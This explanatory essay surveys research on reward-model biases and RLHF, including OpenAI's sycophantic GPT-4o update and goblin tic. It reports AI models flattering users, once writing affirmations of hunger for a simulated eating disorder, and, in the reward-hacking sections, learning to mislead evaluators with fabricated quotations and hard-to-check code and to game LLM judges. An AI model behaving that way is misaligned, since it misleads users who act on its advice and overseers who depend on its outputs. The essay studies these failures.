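To see whether the training data had taught these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 Skywork pairs. When only one response had a list, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. In ordinary pairs, the response with technical terms may also be the better informed one, and raters may choose it for that reason. The people who judged the rewritten pairs saw jargon that came with no extra knowledge. The ordinary pairs would have done little to teach a reward model to penalise jargon.

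The researchers then tried to train the reward models not to favor these features. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. The gains were clearest for vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 22.7 points (95% interval 9.4 to 36.0), and for jargon, where it fell by 17.0 points (2.9 to 31.1).

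So the networks could distinguish vague answers from specific ones, but the original data had not taught them to prefer the specific ones. For structure and sycophancy, miscalibration rose by about 4 points, though 100 pairs are too few to distinguish that from no change. A rise would make sense for lists, since people had shared the reward models' preference and the new examples trained the models against it.

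### What raters choose

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for preferences in seven datasets without naming them in advance, so they could find ones that a test of preselected features would miss. They converted each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents its input with a few features from a larger set, reduced each difference to about four features out of 32. A language model described each feature, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

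Human raters clearly favor some of the habits that reward models encourage. On LMArena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning by 19 points. In a dataset called Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered that chance by 48 points, although about 18% of those raters preferred paragraphs. In HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points. A reward model that scores hedged responses lower may therefore be copying its raters fairly well.

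But raters in different datasets have different preferences. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena and hurt in HH-RLHF. Refusing a request counted against a response by 31 points on LMArena, the largest effect there, while HH-RLHF's raters marked responses down by 14 points for going along with violent or illegal requests. Developers often mix such datasets, and no single score can match both groups' preferences. Some of the conflict in the Bharadwaj study may also be between two groups of people, because the people who judged the rewritten pairs were not the people whose choices trained the reward models.

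These are correlations, but Movva and colleagues also ran an experiment on one of them. They trained a reward model on LMArena votes and tested how often it picked the safe response to a prompt. It did so 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which voters had most clearly rejected a refusal, and trained again. Accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on mathematics or following instructions. The prompts and responses were the same in both runs, so the preference for unsafe answers must have come from the voters' choices.

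The best-known evidence on flattery comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF using 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then predicted the raters' choices from those descriptions. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. The same raters also favoured truthful responses.

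They also tested 266 common misconceptions, comparing responses that corrected a user's misconception with responses that persuasively agreed with it. The preference model (another name for a reward model) behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreement higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also preferred the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

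These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so answers that agreed with the misconceptions were not flattering them. They had no internet access, and some of the false answers were convincing because the researchers had picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts for each one. At least part of the apparent preference for agreement is an inability to check the facts, which collecting more votes from the same kind of rater wouldn't fix.

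Newer data suggests that people reward flattery only slightly. *The State of HUMAINE* (2026), from Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, analyses about 50,000 votes between 51 chatbots, with an LLM judge rating how sycophantic each side was. When all the votes are pooled, being more sycophantic by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by 1.33, which means winning about 57% of the time against an otherwise equal response. But about 60% of this effect comes from differences between the chatbots. After adjusting for each chatbot's overall strength, the multiplier falls to 1.12, or about 53%. A reward model trained on the pooled votes has no information about which chatbot wrote each response, so it would learn a bonus for sycophancy more than twice as large as the true one. Length, which is often suspected of winning votes, did not help in this data.

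Even a reward model that accurately learned raters' preference for flattery could produce a very sycophantic policy. At odds of 1.12 to 1, people still choose the blunter of two otherwise equal responses 47% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, though, those odds mean the reward model scores the flattering response about 0.11 points higher every time. Unless the KL penalty outweighs that small difference, training will keep pushing the policy towards flattery.

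If people choose the list in 60% of otherwise identical pairs only because they have a mild general liking for lists, then by the same arithmetic, a reward model that learned their preference accurately would score the list higher in every pair. When people lean towards a feature, a reward model's higher skew is therefore weak evidence of faulty learning. This doesn't explain the results on length or vagueness, because people leaned away from those features and the reward models leaned towards them.

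Models can also learn to give in to users from training data other than preference comparisons. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every checkpoint after it. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers before it learns from any comparisons, so raters' votes may not fully explain the behavior.

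### Choices learned without their reasons

Many biases can't be attributed neatly to either the raters or the reward model. Even if raters choose well in every case, a reward model may learn to reward features that merely correlate with their choices.

In the Community Alignment data, for example, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. The raters were rejecting irrelevant remarks. A reward model that learned only to penalize mentions of sustainability would also penalize them in answers to questions about recycling, where they are relevant.

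In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) found lessons of this sort in a preference model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. They used sparse autoencoders to break the model's internal activity into 32,000 features at each of six layers, then deleted features one at a time to see how the score changed. To check what a feature meant, Riggs wrote short answers with and without the phrase that seemed to activate it.

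The reward model lowered the scores of responses that said "I don't know". In one pair from the training data, deleting the feature for that phrase raised the chosen response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. On a test prompt where "I don't know" was the intended answer, the model gave higher scores to an irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France and to a "yo mama" joke. It also lowered scores for web addresses, with separate features for the slashes, the dots and the "com".

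When a prompt asked for the capital of France, the reward model scored a correct answer much higher if it also contained "Thank you. No problem!" It also rewarded an assistant that answered correctly and then said that the user was right and it was wrong. This happened with questions about the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Deleting the relevant features lowered these scores but didn't remove the whole bonus, so the features explain only part of it.

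A commenter on the post then searched the training data. The string "https://" appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the chosen one in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. The penalty for web addresses therefore follows the raters' choices. The raters may have had a good reason, because chatbots of that period often invented links, but a model that simply lowers the score for "https://" will penalize genuine links too. Penalizing these strings would also contradict the raters' choice in many pairs, and the commenter asked whether the model handled those by subtler means.

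"Thank you. No problem!" has no such source. The data contained users who said thank you and assistants who answered politely but, as far as Riggs knew, no assistant that thanked itself and then replied. The reward model had apparently learned to reward the polite reply, and still did so when the assistant wrote both halves of the exchange. This is closer to Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces than anything else in this section, because no label covered the case and the model extended a sensible preference to something no rater would want. But the text is readable, and a reader would recognise it as misplaced politeness.

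Riggs warned against reading too much into the model. He called it "pretty bad" because the dataset was inconsistent, the model separated chosen from rejected responses poorly, and the underlying network, GPT-J, was too limited to represent very complex features. He also examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, and his test prompts were short. The study shows that such shortcuts can form, but not how common they are in the reward models companies use now.

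### Errors that separately trained models share

If learning errors were accidents of one training run, developers could train several reward models and average their scores, so that one model's unusually high score would have little effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Helping or Herding?*, using networks that are small by today's standards. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of text. They then trained each copy as a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

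The 25 reward models predicted held-out human choices about equally well. For conversations and summaries, the standard deviation of their accuracy was below one percentage point. But when picking the best of 16 new responses, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. The same raters had labelled the data for both, so these disagreements reflect what the labels did not determine. At the largest model size, picking the best of many summaries by a single model's score beat the starting model 85.3% of the time, and averaging the scores of five separately pretrained models raised this to 90%. Both figures may be too high because a larger reward model trained on the same data judged the comparisons.

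Averaging the five reward models did not correct errors that all five made. When a policy was trained against the average for helpful conversation, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data, so by a simple count the raters did not favor them. Summaries doubled in length, though the data showed only a slight preference for longer ones. Summaries trained for factual consistency instead became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that states little contains little to contradict. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can push a policy toward text on which every reward model extrapolates wrongly in the same direction.

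It is uncertain whether the lists were purely a learning error. Movva and colleagues found a preference for structured layout across their datasets, which include the source of these conversations. But they held length constant, while Eisenstein and colleagues only counted lists, without holding length constant. Raters may have slightly preferred lists among responses of the same length, and the reward models may have exaggerated that preference. Lists may also have occurred alongside something else the reward models rewarded, such as covering more points.

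Shared errors could also come from what the networks learned before they saw any preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two families of pretrained networks, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The two groups favoured words associated with different values. The researchers traced these differences to the original networks. They then trained new reward models from each, controlling for the source and amount of preference data, and the differences persisted. Changing the raters would not remove this kind of bias, nor would averaging ten reward models all built on Llama.

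The style of other chatbots also influences reward models' scores. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of each of ten language models and compared that with the scores from five reward models. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but every reward model's scores had correlations between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative, with the styles of particular language models. The researchers suggest that reward models may come to favour styles familiar from their training data, much of which language models wrote.

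All of this is inductive bias, which *Magical Categories* identified as deciding whatever the labels leave open. Networks trained on similar human text by similar methods decide many of these open cases the same way. In these experiments, they favoured numbered lists, padded summaries, broad overviews and unnecessary technical terms. Even where the raters had no such preference, the reward models' mistakes led to a kind of bad writing that people had long produced.

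## What did the flattery and goblin episodes in ChatGPT show?

Most of the experiments described so far used small or open models, because companies rarely publish how they train the models they sell. OpenAI has twice published a partial account of how an unwanted habit got into ChatGPT. In April 2025, an update made the chatbot flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. From November 2025, a series of newer models kept mentioning goblins, and OpenAI needed months to find the cause. Outsiders can't check most of what OpenAI wrote about either case.

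### The flattering update

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. Many users said its praise was so excessive that they could no longer use the model, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says some replies also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, which it credits to Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote them in the style of inspirational sayings.

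OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 2 May. Its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of a user's earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

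Changing the weights on two reward signals can reverse what training rewards, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the primary signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points above the frank one. If the primary signal carries 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the frank reply leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and training pushes the policy toward flattery.

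Thumbs data also differs from the preference data that most reward models learn from. The crowd-workers in the study by Sharma and colleagues judged replies to other people's misconceptions. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up may be judging praise of their own business plan, usually without a more candid reply to compare it with.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, identify the primary reward signal, or say how the signals were weighted. The explanation is plausible and fits what other researchers have found about raters and flattery, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the thumbs data.

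### Why testing missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and safety tests, asks experienced staff to try the model, and gives it to a small number of users. The automated results for this update generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users, but the people most at risk from flattery were asking for advice in good faith. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it.

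The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up. A model trained that way should do well in the trial whether or not its advice has improved.

Later research suggests that even a much larger trial could have given the same result. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises a paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. When assistants validated people's behaviour in a conflict, those people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship, but they preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more. A rating given straight after the reply doesn't measure the harm to the user's later decisions or to other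 people.

Some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the model and later wrote that "this was the wrong call."

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something had gone wrong. Late that night it quickly reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let personality problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

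Users' wishes were hard to summarise. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that August, many people complained that the new model was neutered and had forgotten their rapport, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon announced that GPT-4o would return for paying users. The complaints show that many users valued a warmth that others might have found cloying, and a single default personality has to suit both groups. They don't show that people wanted as much flattery as the April update gave them, because OpenAI had long since withdrawn it.

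### How goblins got into ChatGPT

The second habit grew more slowly. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. Even at 2.75 times its earlier rate, "goblin" could still be rare, and the company saw little cause for alarm at the time.

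The creatures appeared mostly in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes phrases users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins."

After GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, OpenAI found that the mentions clustered among people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. In the system prompt for Nerdy, OpenAI told the model to be a "playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension through playful language. The published part of the prompt doesn't mention creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". These shares imply that Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

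A playful prompt could explain some of this without any fault in training. To look for a fault, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the model's responses to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to responses with either word.

That figure counts datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the bonus was or how often a response earned one. The comparison also doesn't establish which feature raised the reward. Replies with goblins may be more playful throughout, and the higher reward may have come from the jokes and tone that often accompanied goblins. Zhang and colleagues addressed a similar problem in their study of formatting by removing one feature and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. OpenAI describes no such test for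 goblins. The distinction hardly mattered for the policy, since replies with goblins scored higher either way.

### From one personality to the others

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also became more common in other replies. The company tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Mentions can rise this way and still be clustered in Nerdy replies. If goblins go from 100 to 200 per 10,000 Nerdy replies and from 1 to 2 per 10,000 others, both rates have doubled and the Nerdy rate is still 100 times the other.

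Reinforcement learning adjusts one set of weights that every personality shares, so a habit can carry over from one prompt to another. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through the training data:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses that word more often in the replies it writes during training.
4. Some of those replies go into the data for supervised fine-tuning.
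5. The model learns from that data to use the word even more readily.

The loop also weakens the KL penalty, which penalizes only changes from the starting model. If that model has already learned from its fine-tuning data to mention goblins, the penalty no longer discourages mentioning them and even slightly discourages stopping.

The habit could persist without the personality that started it. OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Staff searched its fine-tuning data and found many examples containing the two words. They also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

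In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread in small open models. They created thousands of replies that all mentioned a goblin and fine-tuned separate models on them under different system prompts. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" later mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When the training prompt was the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher than under others.

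This may still be consistent with what OpenAI saw, because a habit can become many times more common outside the Nerdy prompt and still be rare there. A second experiment more closely resembles the feedback loop. The researchers trained models on goblin replies under one of three prompts, after which the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of replies under the training prompt and 0.4% under others. They then repeated this with models that had first been trained on goblin replies with no system prompt. After that first stage, the models mentioned goblins in 46.4% of replies under other prompts, and the second stage raised the figure to 68.0%. Once a model has a habit across prompts, further training under one prompt can strengthen it under others too. However, these models imitated examples in which every reply had a goblin, whereas OpenAI's model learned from rewards, and its training included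 far fewer goblin replies.

### Getting the goblins out

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so for Codex it relied on an instruction in the prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which told the model never to talk about goblins, pigeons or "other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. People noticed the instruction soon after GPT-5.5 came out in April, and within days OpenAI published its explanation and a command for removing the instruction.

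Such an instruction hides the habit without changing the weights. Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy that works during training. While teaching the model goblin replies under the "helpful assistant" prompt, they added a KL penalty only on its replies without a system prompt, to keep them close to the original model's. In the Qwen model, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%. So a developer may be able to confine a quirk to the training prompt without knowing in advance what the quirk will be, at least in a small model that learns by imitation.

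OpenAI has continued to work on its models' prose, and in September 2026 it published a note on how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna communicate. Wu and colleagues describe the note as addressing stock terminology, awkward phrasing and low-value detail. It consists of goals and selected examples, so it doesn't show how common these habits still are.

### A known weakness and an accident

Anyone who added a reward for users' immediate approval could have predicted more flattery, because people have long flattered one another for advantage and researchers had documented the same behaviour in language models by 2023. But nobody could have predicted goblins from reading the Nerdy prompt. Goblins, wizards and rubber ducks are all ordinary enough in playful English, and OpenAI's account doesn't explain why goblins in particular caught on.

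This difference affects how a developer can look for each habit. A company can write a test for sycophancy before training starts, but OpenAI failed to make one part of its release process. Such a test requires judgement because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an evaluator has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but someone first has to think of counting them. OpenAI did so because one researcher happened to notice a few.

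The habits also correspond roughly to Yudkowsky's two disasters. A thumbs-up records a user's approval fairly well, and the mistake behind the flattery was to give approval too much influence, much as the designers in his permanent-smile story chose smiles as the goal. The goblins are closer to a wrongly learned concept, because the goal of playful conversation was reasonable but the reward gave extra credit to something that merely tends to accompany it. Some readers have gone further and treated the goblins as a small case of the paperclip maximizer, the imagined machine that turns everything into paperclips.

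Both habits nevertheless produced ordinary text. An answer that calls ovens filthy little goblins still gives intelligible advice about ovens. OpenAI observed that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, and the irritation came from seeing so many. Someone who scores replies one at a time would have little reason to object. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspected the same of "rather than". The flattering replies were no stranger than the goblin ones, but they did more damage because people may act on bad advice that they enjoyed reading.

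The goblin episode is weaker evidence about reward models than it first appears, because OpenAI's account refers only to a "reward signal" and doesn't explain how the company built it. Mother Jones reported that human evaluators had ranked the playful responses higher, but OpenAI didn't state this in its post. The company may have trained a reward model on people's choices, or it may equally have given an LLM judge a description of the Nerdy personality and asked it to grade the replies. If people ranked the replies, they may have enjoyed each goblin they saw, and the habit would then have come from human taste, as the flattery did. If an LLM judge graded them, no person may ever have preferred the goblins.

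## Can the text look ordinary and still be empty or misleading?

A fluent argument for a false conclusion and a meaningless paragraph of literary prose both count as mundane output, because a reader can recognise them as attempts at the task. The reward models that preferred vague, jargon-filled answers had a mild version of this problem. In more serious cases, the writing looks competent and the reader has no immediate reason to doubt it.

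### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model can make people worse at spotting its mistakes. The paper calls this effect "unintended sophistry", or "U-Sophistry".

One task was reading comprehension. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against one of two reward models. They fitted the first to people's judgements of similar arguments and the second to votes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena).

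In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote Python programs for difficult algorithmic problems. There weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers first watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest of the problem's tests, out of an average of 34. This crude reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators.

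Human evaluators then judged responses to 250 questions from each task, without knowing whether a response came from the starting model or the trained one. For reading comprehension, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

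| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong responses accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

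The responses were hardly more often correct than before. In the first setting, evaluators did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the increase.

The starting model also invented evidence, but its quotations often had nothing to do with its answer. Some of its arguments began by defending one option and ended up defending the other. After training, the arguments stayed consistent and the evidence looked better. For a question about open-access journals, the starting model made general remarks about how publishers might save money. The trained model supported the same wrong answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, containing economists' names and figures in billions of dollars. An evaluator agreed with the answer because of the statistics, which Wen and colleagues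 describe as fabricated.

The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators could not easily follow them and relied on tests instead. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but the trained model's could pass all three to five, even though it had never seen those tests. In one example, only the trained model's program got past the evaluator, although it passed just 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests and the starting model's program passed 58.3%.

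### Training without the stories

Other researchers later tried to extend this work and found problems in its code. To fit the model's limits, the code had cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. For most questions, the remaining text did not contain the answer, so the policy could do little but guess. The reward models saw the question, the two options and the argument but none of the passage, so they could judge only how convincing the argument sounded.

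When the reviewers repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The supplied starting model already answered "B" to 88.5% of the questions. As in the original experiment, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly.

The reviewers then switched to a model that could read longer texts, had it reason step by step, and gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy then rose significantly along with the reward. They also cut the passages again but kept the new model and the step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy dropped a lot, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the new model or the reasoning must also have made a difference. The reviewers were short of computing time and didn't test those two separately.

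The first author and his colleagues replied that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software and that companies with less computing power may have to do it. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They called their experiment a "model organism", meaning an example of a problem that researchers build to study it. That description doesn't fit the original paper well, because the paper contrasted itself with such work and said the behaviour "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". The paper also didn't mention that the passages had been cut.

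Their argument about busy readers has some merit. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read, and the evaluators had three. A policy will also sometimes face questions that it can't answer and raters can't check. The crowd-workers who judged misconceptions for Sharma and colleagues had no internet access either. In such cases, the policy can only earn a higher score by sounding right. But a training run made up almost entirely of such questions is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary RLHF, where a policy can usually raise its score by being right.

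Despite the criticism, the human results still support a narrower claim, that optimizing a score can produce text that misleads attentive people. Even if the training was artificial, the evaluators accepted more wrong answers after it. The reviewers' corrected policy was right more often, but they did not repeat the human study, and nobody has measured whether people found the policy's remaining mistakes easier or harder to spot.

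The programming result also holds up better than the reading one. The reviewers found that the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

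### Prose that sounds literary

Unlike reading comprehension questions, fiction has no right answer to check the text against, so a scorer may reward writing that has no real content. In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich criticised the model's fiction for using literary-sounding phrases that made little sense. He believed training had led GPT-5 to write what other language models would rate highly.

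*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP published in The Star, describes Heilig's follow-up on OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. He began with three short, plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding words related to the body, the atmosphere of film noir, or technology. He asked the models to rate each version out of 10 for literary quality and repeated the tests many times.

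The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features turned on. One of the most extreme versions included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum" and also scored well. (In theology, the eschaton is the end of the world.) When Heilig added nonsense to arguments and asked the models to evaluate them, the verdicts changed, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. This matters more than overrating a strange sentence, because added nonsense should not affect how an argument is judged.

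Heilig's study had not been peer reviewed when the report appeared in March 2026. It covered only OpenAI's models, and the company has released newer ones since. His question also leaves room for doubt, because some experimental poetry looks much like his extreme versions, and a model could rate a line highly for literary quality without treating it as meaningful.

His explanation in terms of GPT-5's training is an inference, because the tests measure how models judge text, not which rewards OpenAI used. A model might learn from human writing to associate dense, abstract sentences with literary prestige, which could affect both its fiction and its ratings without any reward from another model.

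Older models had a similar weakness. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) tested models on statements that seem deep but mean nothing, which psychologists call "pseudo-profound bullshit". GPT-4 and most of the other models rated these statements above the midpoint of the profundity scale. Asking the models to reason step by step had no measurable effect, but giving GPT-4 a few examples first brought its ratings below the midpoint and closer to people's. The general bias therefore predates GPT-5, although GPT-5's training may have strengthened it.

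Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved in Heilig's study, told AFP it wasn't clear to him that people are so different. People can admire things they don't understand. The comparison would be easier to settle if human readers rated Heilig's sentences under the same instructions.

After Heilig published his first tests, he noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He took this to mean that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. Another possible explanation is that newer models were trained on his published examples. Either way, a model that recognises particular phrases may still overrate new ones of the same kind, and the later models in his study continued to rate nonsense highly.

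A developer who reads only a judge's explanation of its rating could easily miss the feature that raised the score. *What is Good?* (2026) studied two reasoning models as they rated texts ranging from classic literature to informal writing online. The models' ratings depended much more on structure and voice than on vocabulary alone, and their stated reasons did not always match how they scored. Heilig's extreme versions differ from his plain text in both sentence structure and vocabulary, so either or both could have contributed to the high ratings.

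### Training a model to be funny

Heilig compared texts he had written himself, while a small experiment on jokes trained a policy on an LLM judge's scores. In *Generating the funniest joke with RL (according to GPT-4.1)*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, a user called agg had Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, write jokes for GPT-4.1 to score. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

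At first, GPT-4.1 rated how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, and Qwen kept repeating classic jokes. Agg then wrote a more detailed rubric that also rewarded originality. The score rose steadily, and Qwen learned to write absurdities and add "bonus jokes" after the punchline. GPT-4.1 gave one joke 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 out of 10 for originality, helped by a bonus about a tiny alien spaceship. The policies trained on medical rubrics had also learned to add material, but their judge checked answers against a list of facts, while Qwen could raise its score with just a second attempt at a joke.

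Agg thought the rubric had given originality too much weight, so in a second version the judge rated only how funny a joke was, taking originality into account. The score rose again. One of the two best jokes was about a timeshare in hell, and GPT-4.1 favored jokes about people being scammed by the devil so strongly that agg restarted the training from an earlier checkpoint.

A few hours later, this produced what agg called "The Funniest Joke of All Time". It starts with a cat and a laser pointer, which is a good setup. The cat then speaks and gets fired. Wizardry, a portal to a "Realm of Snacks" and mice who form a union follow, and the story ends with a LinkedIn message sent by accident. Each piece could belong to a joke, and the last line comes where a punchline should. But the pieces have little to do with one another, and agg did not find the results funny.

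Better instructions helped some judges. One reader asked Claude to rate the joke, and it gave 6 out of 10 but struggled to explain it. When the reader added that there would be many jokes, some good and some bad, and asked for complete honesty, the rating fell to 3 and the criticism became accurate. Another person tried a similar approach, and Claude called the joke disjointed but still gave it 7. Someone else in the discussion found no prompt that reliably got OpenAI's models to rate it below 7 or 8, even after telling them that non sequiturs aren't funny.

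The experiment was informal, with one policy, one main judge and no controlled survey of human readers. Qwen may also have tended to write about cats and hell before training. Still, the experiment shows how easily a policy can learn the outward features of a joke from a judge that rewards them. One reader tried a variant that rewarded a different model for being unfunny, and the text became obvious gibberish.

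### What it takes to notice

Wen and colleagues compare their results with an earlier case, in which a summariser trained on a measure of word overlap produced summaries that people could barely read. A developer who reads a few of those summaries will reject them. Similarly, Agg could tell that the high scores were undeserved just by reading the bonus jokes. But a developer who reads a wrong answer with a tidy argument may miss the error and conclude that the model has improved.

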